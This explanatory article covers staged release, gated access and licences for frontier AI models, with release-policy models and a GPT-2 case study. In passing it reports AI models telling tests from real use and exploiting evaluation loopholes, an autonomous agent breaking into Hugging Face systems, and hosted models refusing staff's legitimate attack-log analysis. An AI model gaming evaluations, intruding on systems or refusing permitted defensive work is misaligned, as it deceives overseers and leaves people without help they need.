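# Staged release, gated access and licensing as controls on frontier AI models

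## What are staged release, gated access and licence restrictions?

Staged release, gated access and licence restrictions are three ways for an AI developer to limit the spread of a new model. Staging limits when people get the model, gating limits who gets it, and a licence limits what they may use it for. Developers have applied all three to frontier models, the most capable models of their day, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they worried that some users would use the models for disinformation, fraud or hacking. How well each one works depends heavily on whether the model runs on the developer's computers or the user's own.

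### Weights and copies

Training an AI model mostly produces its weights, the learned numbers that turn a user's input into an answer. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The weights, however, are stored in files that cost very little to copy. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

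A developer can keep a model's weights private and offer hosted access, where the model runs on the provider's computers. Users reach it through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the licence restricts how they are used. People often call such models "open source", but most come without the training code and data, and some have restrictive licences.

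The provider of a hosted model can log requests, limit their number, block an account or replace the model with a corrected version for all users at once. It can also shut the model down. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation.

These controls do not reach copies that people have already downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use among the five properties that distinguish open models. Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, can remove a model's files, which stops many casual users, but people who already have the files can keep them and pass them on. A developer can also publish a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it. A developer can therefore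 open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese model developer Z.AI co-wrote, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field.

Developers may still be able to monitor some uses of a model after it is downloaded, because many users rent a copy from a commercial hosting service, which knows which model it is running and could cooperate. A model that is free to download can also be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, took at least eight specialised chips costing a total of about $200,000. That cost excludes many people, but the developer doesn't choose whom it excludes, and smaller versions of a model may run on a personal computer.

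Some users want a local copy of a model because it stays the same, although that permanence worries others. A provider can change a hosted model without notice or retire it, and a scientist who built an experiment on it can then no longer repeat the experiment.

### When, who and what for

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides before each one whether to proceed. Each step can add a group of users, a feature or a larger version of the model. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the intervals between steps as time for the developer to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. Substantial research of this kind generally takes several weeks, and sometimes years.

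A delay between release stages works as a control only if what the developer observes during it can change the decision to proceed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 when it announced the model on 16 July 2026, and released the weights eleven days later. If nothing observed in those eleven days could have stopped the release of the weights, the delay was only a launch schedule. The developer also has to guard whatever it has not yet released. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, leaked twelve days into its hosted stage.

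Gating means that the developer, or someone acting for it, approves each person or organisation before they get access. A provider that hosts the model can cancel this access later, but a gate on downloads only controls who gets the files. Such a gate can be easy to pass. According to *Gating Group Collections*, Hugging Face's instructions for organisations that share models on its site, the site by default grants every request as soon as the user agrees to share contact details. An organisation that wants to choose among applicants has to switch on manual review. Organisations can reject an accepted user at any time, which bars the user from the model's page but doesn't affect files they have already downloaded. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism, because approved researchers can share passwords, screens or the weights, but still counts the gate as a barrier.

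A licence is the set of terms on which the developer lets others use the model. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use as long as users keep the required notices. Other licences include use restrictions, which forbid named uses such as surveillance. Some terms aim to prevent harm, while others protect the developer's business or meet a legal duty. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats the licence as an attribute attached to the weights rather than a component of the model. Because the terms are only attached, the weights work just as well for a user who ignores them, which makes licences a weak safety measure. A provider that hosts a model can spot a breach in its logs and cut the user off, but the developer of a downloaded model must first find out about the breach and then take legal action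 at its own expense.

| Control | What it limits | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | When | The developer can watch use at each step, then pause the schedule or step back | Publication is final; the developer can still hold back later sizes or versions |
| Gated access | Who | The developer sees what each account does, and can tighten the criteria or cancel approval | The developer sees who asked for the files and can refuse new requests; existing copies remain |
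| Licence | What for | Logs can reveal breaches; the developer can revise the terms and end access | The developer sees no use by default; it can put new terms on new versions and sue over breaches |

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face reviewed generative-model releases from 2018 to 2022 and arranged them along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders audit and study more of the system but leave the developer with less control over what happens to it. The gradient gave people a better basis for debating release than "open versus closed".

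Staged release fits awkwardly among the six levels because it describes a change in access more than a fixed level of access. GPT-2 is placed there only because of how it was first released; anyone can download it today. Kapoor and colleagues instead separate who may have access, for what purposes, and how access changes over time, and the three controls are based on this division. Bengio and colleagues' version of the gradient has seven levels. It adds one for fine-tuning through an API and one for downloads with use restrictions, and it drops staged release, which their report treats as a strategy for reducing risk.

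Structured access has a different origin, in the debate over publication norms in AI. Researchers had mostly asked which information to share and which to withhold. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that a model is a tool as well as information, so a developer can let people use the tool while withholding the information. This requires controls on who may use the model and how. It also requires controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain the model can remove its safeguards.

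Shevlane argues for hosting models because partial disclosure works badly. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive replies, published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Only users who found a substitute for that code online could use the model, and they could use it without restriction. Publishing a different selection of parts would not have limited the model to good uses either. By this reasoning, the release of GPT-2 was not structured access, since OpenAI only chose which files to publish and when. OpenAI did use structured access for its successor, GPT-3, by keeping the weights, approving users, and sorting proposed uses into allowed, forbidden and case by case.

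### The controls combined

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, releases it in three steps. In March, it opens a hosted preview to forty approved organisations. In May, it lets anyone with an account use the model. In September, it publishes the weights under a licence that forbids using the model for fraud. The three-step schedule is a staged release, limiting the preview to approved organisations is gated access, and the ban on fraud is a licence restriction.

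Suppose someone finds a way to make Heron run convincing scams. If this happens in April, the developer can trace the account, suspend it and postpone the May opening. If it happens in June, the developer can add a filter that covers every user and close the offending accounts, though the offenders may open new ones. If it happens in October, the developer can publish a repaired Heron, ask hosting sites to drop the old one and sue any scammer it can identify, but the files released in September will keep working wherever they are.

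One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested a staged release, with papers published first, then an API, then weights. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists staged access among its examples of safety mitigations: a developer might at first limit an API to vetted users and hold back the weights, then widen access based on monitoring.

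### Licences and permits

In AI policy, "licensing" can also mean a government's permission to build or release a model. Calling this permission a "permit" avoids confusion with a developer's licence, which binds the model's users rather than the developer. A company that needs a permit could still publish its model under a very permissive licence, and one that doesn't need a permit could still impose strict terms on users.

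Staging, gating and licences are all, in their basic form, the developer's own decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says this of both the release gradient and structured access, and proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead. EU law falls between the two. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to restricting or withdrawing a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, for example by adjusting its licence. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls and demands for access to a model, start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Even then, developers do not have to wait for approval before launch.

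### Reuse and contestability

Very different releases can be compared by reuse and by timing. Reuse covers who runs a model, alters it or builds on it, and a control should be judged by how far it changed that. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, including many derivative models, which people make from an existing model by further training, merging or compression. Launch dates are a poor guide to reuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four milestones for each model: its announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and the date on which a given kind of user can deploy it. A national laboratory may be able to deploy a model long before a small hospital can.

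Less reuse does not necessarily mean that a gate has succeeded, because the gate may have shut out a hospital while a fraudster could still get the same capability from another model or a leaked copy.

Contestability is the extent to which outsiders can learn the reasons for a release decision, test the evidence and get the decision changed. The word usually refers to decisions that algorithms make about people, such as whether to grant a loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) uses it for challenges that aim to reverse such a decision. Here it applies to a company's decision about releasing its own model.

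Restricting access to a model concentrates power. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of closed models decide alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, and they see open weights as a way to share that decision more widely. Shevlane argues that downloading a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. On this view, the power to set common rules is shared only if a wider system of governance can overrule the developer. Neither side denies that a developer who restricts a model holds power over people outside the company.

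Health care has faced a similar problem. In 1997 Norman Daniels and James Sabin asked what could make an insurer's refusal to fund a treatment legitimate to the patients who are denied it. They required relevant reasons, publicity, appeals and enforcement, as *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* explains. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes similar requirements for AI and adds that reviewers need a right to see the record. Together, these requirements provide five checks for model releases.

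1. Has the developer published its reasons? Companies rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions, Solaiman and colleagues observe. The EU Code requires a detailed justification, but the developer sends it to the Commission's AI Office.
2. Can outsiders test the evidence? A score on a private test fails this check. A test that another laboratory can rerun on the same version of the model passes.
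3. Does an independent party have access? Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.
4. Is there a route of appeal, with an impartial reviewer, a deadline and a remedy? Hugging Face's gating tool has none built in: a user whom the organisation rejects cannot request access again.
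5. Can the developer still reverse the decision? It can lift a restriction at any time, and it can withdraw a hosted model. It cannot undo the publication of weights, so an appeal against that step has to succeed before the download begins. Yet published weights are also what lets outsiders test a model most freely, without asking the developer for anything.

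## Why would delaying or limiting a release reduce harm?

People who favour holding a model back usually give one or more of four reasons. A small release lets the developer find problems before a large one. A developer that keeps the weights can still withdraw the model. Barriers to access deter casual wrongdoers, even if experts get round them. And a delay gives defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, time to prepare. These reasons depend on different conditions, so a restriction can succeed on one count and fail on another. The arguments about misuse all assume that the people shut out can't easily get the same capability elsewhere.

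### Harm compared with what?

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues point out that accurate information about pandemic pathogens is already on the public internet. A study that shows only that a language model can give this information therefore hasn't shown that releasing the model makes an attack more likely.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework for measuring marginal risk has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how much of that threat exists without open models and what defences are already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. The risks might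 still be real, but those six studies alone did not establish that open models increase them.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in early 2024, judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated hunting of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. It judged the risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because a fine-tuned image model lets non-experts make pictures that once took skill with Photoshop. The judgement about software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, an assumption that may no longer hold in 2026.

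Estimates of how much risk a release adds also depend on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that some companies compare a new model with their own previous one and others with competitors' models, so their results aren't comparable. Comparing each model with the last one can also hide a gradual build-up of risk, which Bengio and colleagues called the "boiling frog" scenario in the 2025 edition of their report. Ten releases that each raise a risk by a tolerable 5% would together raise it by 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues against comparing a planned open release with hosted models, because providers can later take hosted models down.

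Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a developer deciding whether to release a model should disregard the models its rivals are about to publish. Researchers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same work, but if everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe would have each researcher ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is good for setting a norm, but it doesn't predict what one developer's restraint will achieve. If a single rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to it, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*.

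Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. Even a perfect comparison wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model, because Kapoor and colleagues' framework doesn't weigh the benefits of openness and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### Learning from a small release

Unforeseen risks are the best reason to release a model gradually. Gipiškis and colleagues note that whatever goes wrong during a gradual, hosted release may do less damage. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman showed in 2023 that firms should also adopt a risky, transformative technology gradually, to give themselves time to learn about the risks. Adoption should be slower still when the technology is growing faster and when setbacks could do large damage.

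A staged release can reveal problems early only if the first users resemble the later ones. Forty vetted companies will soon discover whether a model deletes their files, but they are unlikely to use it for romance scams, which may be the problem the developer most needs to know about. A pilot among trusted partners is therefore much better at exposing accidents than misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, accordingly lists staged deployment as a remedy for an AI system's mistakes. For misuse, it proposes other measures, including monitoring and limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users.

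A developer may also learn very little from staging a model that is only slightly better than those already in public use. Many people have already tried the older models for good and bad purposes, and a developer that tests thoroughly before launch and monitors carefully afterwards would have little left to find out. This is a strong objection to staging every routine upgrade, but a weaker one for a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which independent evaluators found far better than any public model at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

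The objection also assumes that testing is good. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer can learn more from a limited release when its laboratory results are less trustworthy.

### Keeping the power to withdraw

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but can't recall weights once they are published. This gives a developer that thinks its model is probably safe, but isn't sure, a reason to host it first. When the possible harm is severe, being able to withdraw the model can justify giving up some of the benefits of open release, even if open release would most likely have gone well.

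This option helps only if the developer would notice the harm, would act on it, and can prevent theft of the weights in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safe. The filters on a hosted model can fail. A provider that sees a user hunting for software flaws also can't easily tell whether to intervene, because security engineers do this as a normal part of their job.

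A developer that can withdraw a hosted model from a criminal can also withdraw it from a hospital or a newspaper, which may have built its work around the model. Kapoor and colleagues add that when many users rely on a few models, a single failure can spread widely. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two hardware flaws that became major security risks because so many computers used chips from the same few designers. This concentration of power is a drawback of hosted access even when the controls work as intended.

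### Deterring casual misuse

A control can be useful even if a determined expert would beat it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who gain most from a publication because they are skilled enough to apply it but could not have produced it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A paper with a new scientific idea mostly helps strong research teams, while weights help people who couldn't afford to train a model.

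The same reasoning applies to built-in safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests for malware. Anyone with the weights and some expertise can remove them, but somebody who wants to harass an ex-partner that evening may not bother or know how. The safeguards therefore reduce harm only if enough would-be wrongdoers give up easily and the skilled ones don't help them. The second condition often fails, because once one person has altered an image model and shared the result, everyone else can use it without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

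Safeguards also block some legitimate users, sometimes when they urgently need help. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a case from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The company's staff first asked hosted frontier models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted, self-hosted model in reserve.

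### Time for defenders

The case for a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before the public does, comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and the public later, often after 90 days. OpenAI borrowed the term for this practice when it called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

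Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the analogy carries over to AI in general. They list the factors that determine whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, it matters whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other, and whether they can understand and apply it. Both factors apply to defenders too, but it also matters how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

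Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

Many misuses of AI are more like the locks, because they exploit weaknesses that no software update can fix. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Automatic detectors help somewhat, but an attacker who has the detector can discard whatever it catches. When researchers filtered fake news articles written by their model Grover in this way, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would do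 more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

A delay before wider release should help most when defenders have something specific to do in that time. Shah and colleagues give the example of using AI to rapidly patch critical infrastructure, so that attackers who later get the same capability find fewer vulnerabilities to exploit.

### The chance of a head start

Even where a fix exists, defenders must deploy it before attackers catch up. Commey's paper, first written in July 2026, expresses this race as a formula with three quantities.

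- **λ (lambda)** is the adversary's substitution rate: how quickly sophisticated attackers get a substitute, meaning another model or a copy that gives them the capability in question. They might build it, steal it, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. The average wait is 1/λ years.
- **μ (mu)** is the defenders' deployment rate: how quickly the selected defenders turn early access into working protection. Their average time is 1/μ years.
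- **τ (tau)** is the length of the window in years, after which everyone gets the model.

Commey assumes that each rate stays constant, so an attacker who has searched in vain for six months is no closer to success than on the first day. The chance that defenders deploy before both the attackers' substitute and the public release is then:

**μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))**

The first part is the chance that the defenders finish first, given that one side does. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window. The table has worked examples for two one-year windows.

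| | Slow defenders, fast attackers | Fast defenders, slower attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment rate μ | 0.5 (two years on average) | 2.5 (about five months) |
| Substitution rate λ | 4 (three months on average) | 0.95 (about one year) |
| Defenders finish first | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Attackers finish first | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Neither finishes within the year | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Both windows last a year, but the second is more than six times as likely to give defenders a head start. In the first case, even an endless window would give them only a 0.11 chance, whereas doubling their speed would raise it to 0.20. In the second, a six-month window is enough for a 0.60 chance. A developer that wants to protect people may do better to pay for patching than to delay the release.

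The formula assumes that defenders act as a single team, that their patches always work, and that they never leak the model. Its constant λ also can't represent a sudden event, such as a rival publishing comparable weights. Nobody has measured either rate in the formula. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but an attacker might steal a model sooner than that, or need much longer to use one well.

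### When restriction delays the wrong people

Most defenders will not be selected for early access, so they will have to look for substitutes too. Commey models how quickly they find them with a separate rate, λ_D. If attackers find substitutes faster than these excluded defenders (λ > λ_D), restriction leaves attackers with the capability for longer than the defenders. This is plausible when a criminal group is willing to steal and a volunteer maintainer is not. In Commey's baseline, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and excluded defenders wait 1.43. After one year of restriction, 39% of attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50% of excluded defenders.

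An immediate release gives the capability to everyone who would otherwise still lack it. If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, the group that is slower to find substitutes gains more from release. That group can easily be the attackers. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ = 0.2 and defenders at λ_D = 1.5, release would add about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders over a year. Attackers can also gain more even when they find substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

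Casual wrongdoers have almost no way to find a substitute for the model, so an open release gives them nearly its full benefit. Restricting release can therefore be effective against a petty criminal even when it is pointless against a state agency.

To weigh all this together, Commey compares four policies by their overall effect on welfare:

- controlled access, with no public release of the weights;
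- a defender-first window, followed by public release;
- immediate release of weights with default safeguards;
- immediate release of weights with minimal restrictions.

With the baseline inputs, the window ranks first, followed closely by release with safeguards, then controlled access, and finally minimal restriction. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped windows at two years and advises against treating the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation.

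Commey then varied thirteen inputs at once and recorded which policy came out best at each of 2,048 combinations. Under the main bounds, weights with safeguards was best at 43.6% of combinations, the window at 31.3%, controlled access at 18.3% and minimal restriction at 6.8%. These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best at only 7.7% of combinations under narrower bounds, but at 32.3% under wider ones, almost level with the 33.4% for weights with safeguards.

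The results are more informative about what favours each policy. Controlled access came out best at 2.5% of the points with the least casual misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Its share was 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' speed and 12.9% in the fastest. The assumed benefits of openness had a larger effect than attackers' speed, with controlled access falling from 31.5% to 6.5% as those benefits grew. Two people could agree about attackers and still rank the policies differently because they disagree about the value of privacy, competition and local control.

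### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

In *The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues use a three-player game to study how long a defender-first window should last. An AI laboratory moves first and chooses whether to release its model publicly, give the defender access for a set period before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then compete over one or more software flaws for up to 48 rounds, each representing a week.

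The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can also find the flaw by working backwards from the shipped patch. The defender and attacker each attempt one step per week, and their chance of success depends on which AI model they have. The laboratory wants to limit the damage, but each week of delay makes it worse off.

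Nobody has measured those weekly chances, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them in five roles, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. In each role, it read the same benchmark results and developers' documentation and estimated the success rates for five successive models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The averages imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview would need about seven weeks to build an exploit, while a defender with the same model would need about ten to ship a patch. An attacker left with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, would need nearly twelve. This explains why giving everybody a better model increased attacks and did little for the defender, while giving it to the defender first helped considerably, which was the researchers' main result.

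They tested the result by drawing 150 sets of success rates for each new model from the range of the five roles' estimates. The welfare gain in the table is relative to public release, and one unit equals a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which a window was best | Median window | Mean welfare gain (10th to 90th percentile) | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
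| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 4.06 (0.15 to 8.43) | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 2.94 (0.00 to 5.56) | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 1.31 (0.00 to 2.71) | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 2.17 (0.66 to 3.66) | 23% |

The gain is smallest for the minor upgrade between two versions of Claude Opus, which supports the doubt about staging such upgrades. For two of the four models, the gain at the 10th percentile is zero.

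The high percentages in the second column offer only limited reassurance, because the draws rely on one language model playing five roles rather than five independent experts, and so cover only a narrow kind of uncertainty. The table also assumes a single flaw. With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview doubles to 24 weeks, or about 168 days, and the researchers never model more than three. They had no data on how much is lost by delaying, so they chose a value themselves. They acknowledge that converting rounds to calendar time is approximate, and that the game shows which strategy helps but not exactly how long it should last.

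The most serious weakness in Landolt and colleagues' analysis is its assumption that the attacker can't get a better model elsewhere. Under that assumption, the attacker must use the old model until the laboratory releases the new one, so a delay is almost certain to protect defenders. But if the attacker finds substitutes at Commey's lower rate (λ = 0.95 per year), the chance of finding one within 168 days is 35%, and at the higher rate (λ = 4) it is 84%. Landolt and colleagues show why a capability gap would help defenders, but not whether a laboratory can create that gap by waiting.

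### Making defenders use the time

Early access helps only if the defender acts on it. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers a bank that uses an AI model to search its own software for flaws while an attacker does the same. The bank repairs what it finds, but the attacker needs only one flaw to get in. Early access gives the bank time to find and repair flaws, and legal liability for the harm from a breach determines how hard it works during that time.

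Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even when the bank has a window of early access. Greater liability leads the bank to repair more flaws, but an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear will hurry to use them first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window weakens this effect because the bank can repair more while the attacker is still shut out, and with a long enough window full liability becomes the best rule. If delaying everyone else's access has serious drawbacks, a shorter window with partial liability may be better.

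Depending on these costs, the best policy in the model can be to withhold, stage or release at once. When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staging is best in more circumstances, but the window doesn't necessarily get longer. The results apply when the bank starts with few exposed flaws, but many real organisations start with more.

### Who chooses, and who profits

These models offer little guidance on which defenders should get access first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders preferential access to AI, distinguishes "keystone" defenders from critical organisations with immature security. A large software company could protect millions of customers quickly, while a small water utility may need the help more but be less able to use it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview excluded, among others, independent researchers who look for flaws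 in return for rewards. In Commey's model, excluding them is a loss because different defenders know different software, and a few large firms using the same tool may miss flaws that an independent researcher would notice.

The developer that makes the selection also has money at stake. Hosted access brings in subscriptions and usage data and keeps customers dependent, even if it delays no attackers. Commey points out that a laboratory may therefore restrict a model more than is good for society. Open release can be self-serving too, for instance when it undercuts a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse. Landolt and colleagues also warn that a laboratory that loses revenue every week it waits may end the window before defenders are ready. A safety argument can be sound despite a commercial motive, but the motive is a good reason to ask the developer how many defenders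 have deployed a fix and how long it expects attackers to need.

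## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld most of it. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue almost any opening a user typed. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a passable news story with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz, although a result that good often took several tries. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), about thirteen times as many as its predecessor.

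OpenAI at first released only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code, fearing that people would use the model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". In its announcement, quoted at length in the forum post *the hacker learns to trust*, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss when they should publish risky work.

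*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes OpenAI as unsure how worried to be about GPT-2. A senior member of OpenAI recalled colleagues saying that the model shouldn't come out before the US midterm elections of November 2018. The same person said that OpenAI also wanted to take a symbolic stand, because publication habits would be hard to change quickly once models became dangerous. OpenAI therefore wanted both to limit misuse of GPT-2 and to get researchers used to restraint, and there is much weaker evidence that it achieved the first aim than the second.

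### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI set no schedule for releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began calling the plan a "staged release" in May, when it published the second size.

| 2019 | OpenAI published | Others published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124M model | |
| May | 355M model, samples of the larger models' output, a basic detector | Training code and smaller versions of Grover, a similar model for fake news |
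| August | 774M model, a template agreement for sharing models | OpenGPT-2, a copy of the 1.5B model; Nvidia's code for training an 8.3B model |
| September | | Salesforce's 1.6B model, CTRL; the largest Grover |
| November | 1.5B model, a better detector | |

In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774M model, could still change its plan to release the largest model. Other organisations had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its plan, partly to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". People still study this release because no other staged release has had that purpose.

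### What the partners found

Four research institutions helped OpenAI study the models. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of the model. The partners worked under non-commercial agreements that, according to Shevlane, barred them from using the larger models outside the agreed project or passing them on.

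The best-known result came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell. They showed some people a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and others one of three stories GPT-2 had written from the article's opening. Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of their account, reports that 83% of readers found the real article credible, compared with 72% in one of the groups that read a GPT-2 story. In the same post that released the 774M model, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

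The comparison rests on one news story and about 125 readers per text. The researchers discarded the least convincing outputs before the survey, so they measured what GPT-2 could do with a human editor. That was a sensible way to imitate a propagandist, but the results are weak evidence of what unsupervised mass production could achieve. The methodological appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes a first stage with these same four groups, and the synthetic stories in that stage came from the 355M model. The most alarming figure in the debate therefore appears to describe a version that anyone had been able to download since May.

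Cornell also scored the three larger models for credibility out of 10, giving the 355M model 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase of 0.19 as a reason to release the largest model. It was judging marginal risk against its own previous release, the 774M model, which had already brought a larger increase of 0.65.

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the peer-reviewed version, Kreps, McCain and Brundage found that people largely could not tell synthetic stories from human ones, but that reading the synthetic stories did little to change their views on policy. Kreps and McCain had early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Brundage worked for OpenAI.

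The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. The experiment showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had tried or that the propaganda would have won recruits.

OpenAI trained a classifier that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which it considered too low for use on its own. If a website received a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the classifier also misjudged 5% of human posts, it would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would correctly flag 9,990 posts and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and that fine-tuning made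 detection even harder.

OpenAI released the full model anyway, so it evidently didn't require adequate detection before release. In its August and November announcements, it also didn't specify a credibility score or an amount of misuse that would have stopped the next step. OpenAI learned more about the model from its partners' work, but there is no sign that this changed the schedule.

### The copies

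By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. The one that attracted the most attention was a single undergraduate in Germany, Connor Leahy. He announced in June that he had copied the 1.5B model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to. He had spent around 200 hours on it and used free computing from Google that he valued at about $43,000.

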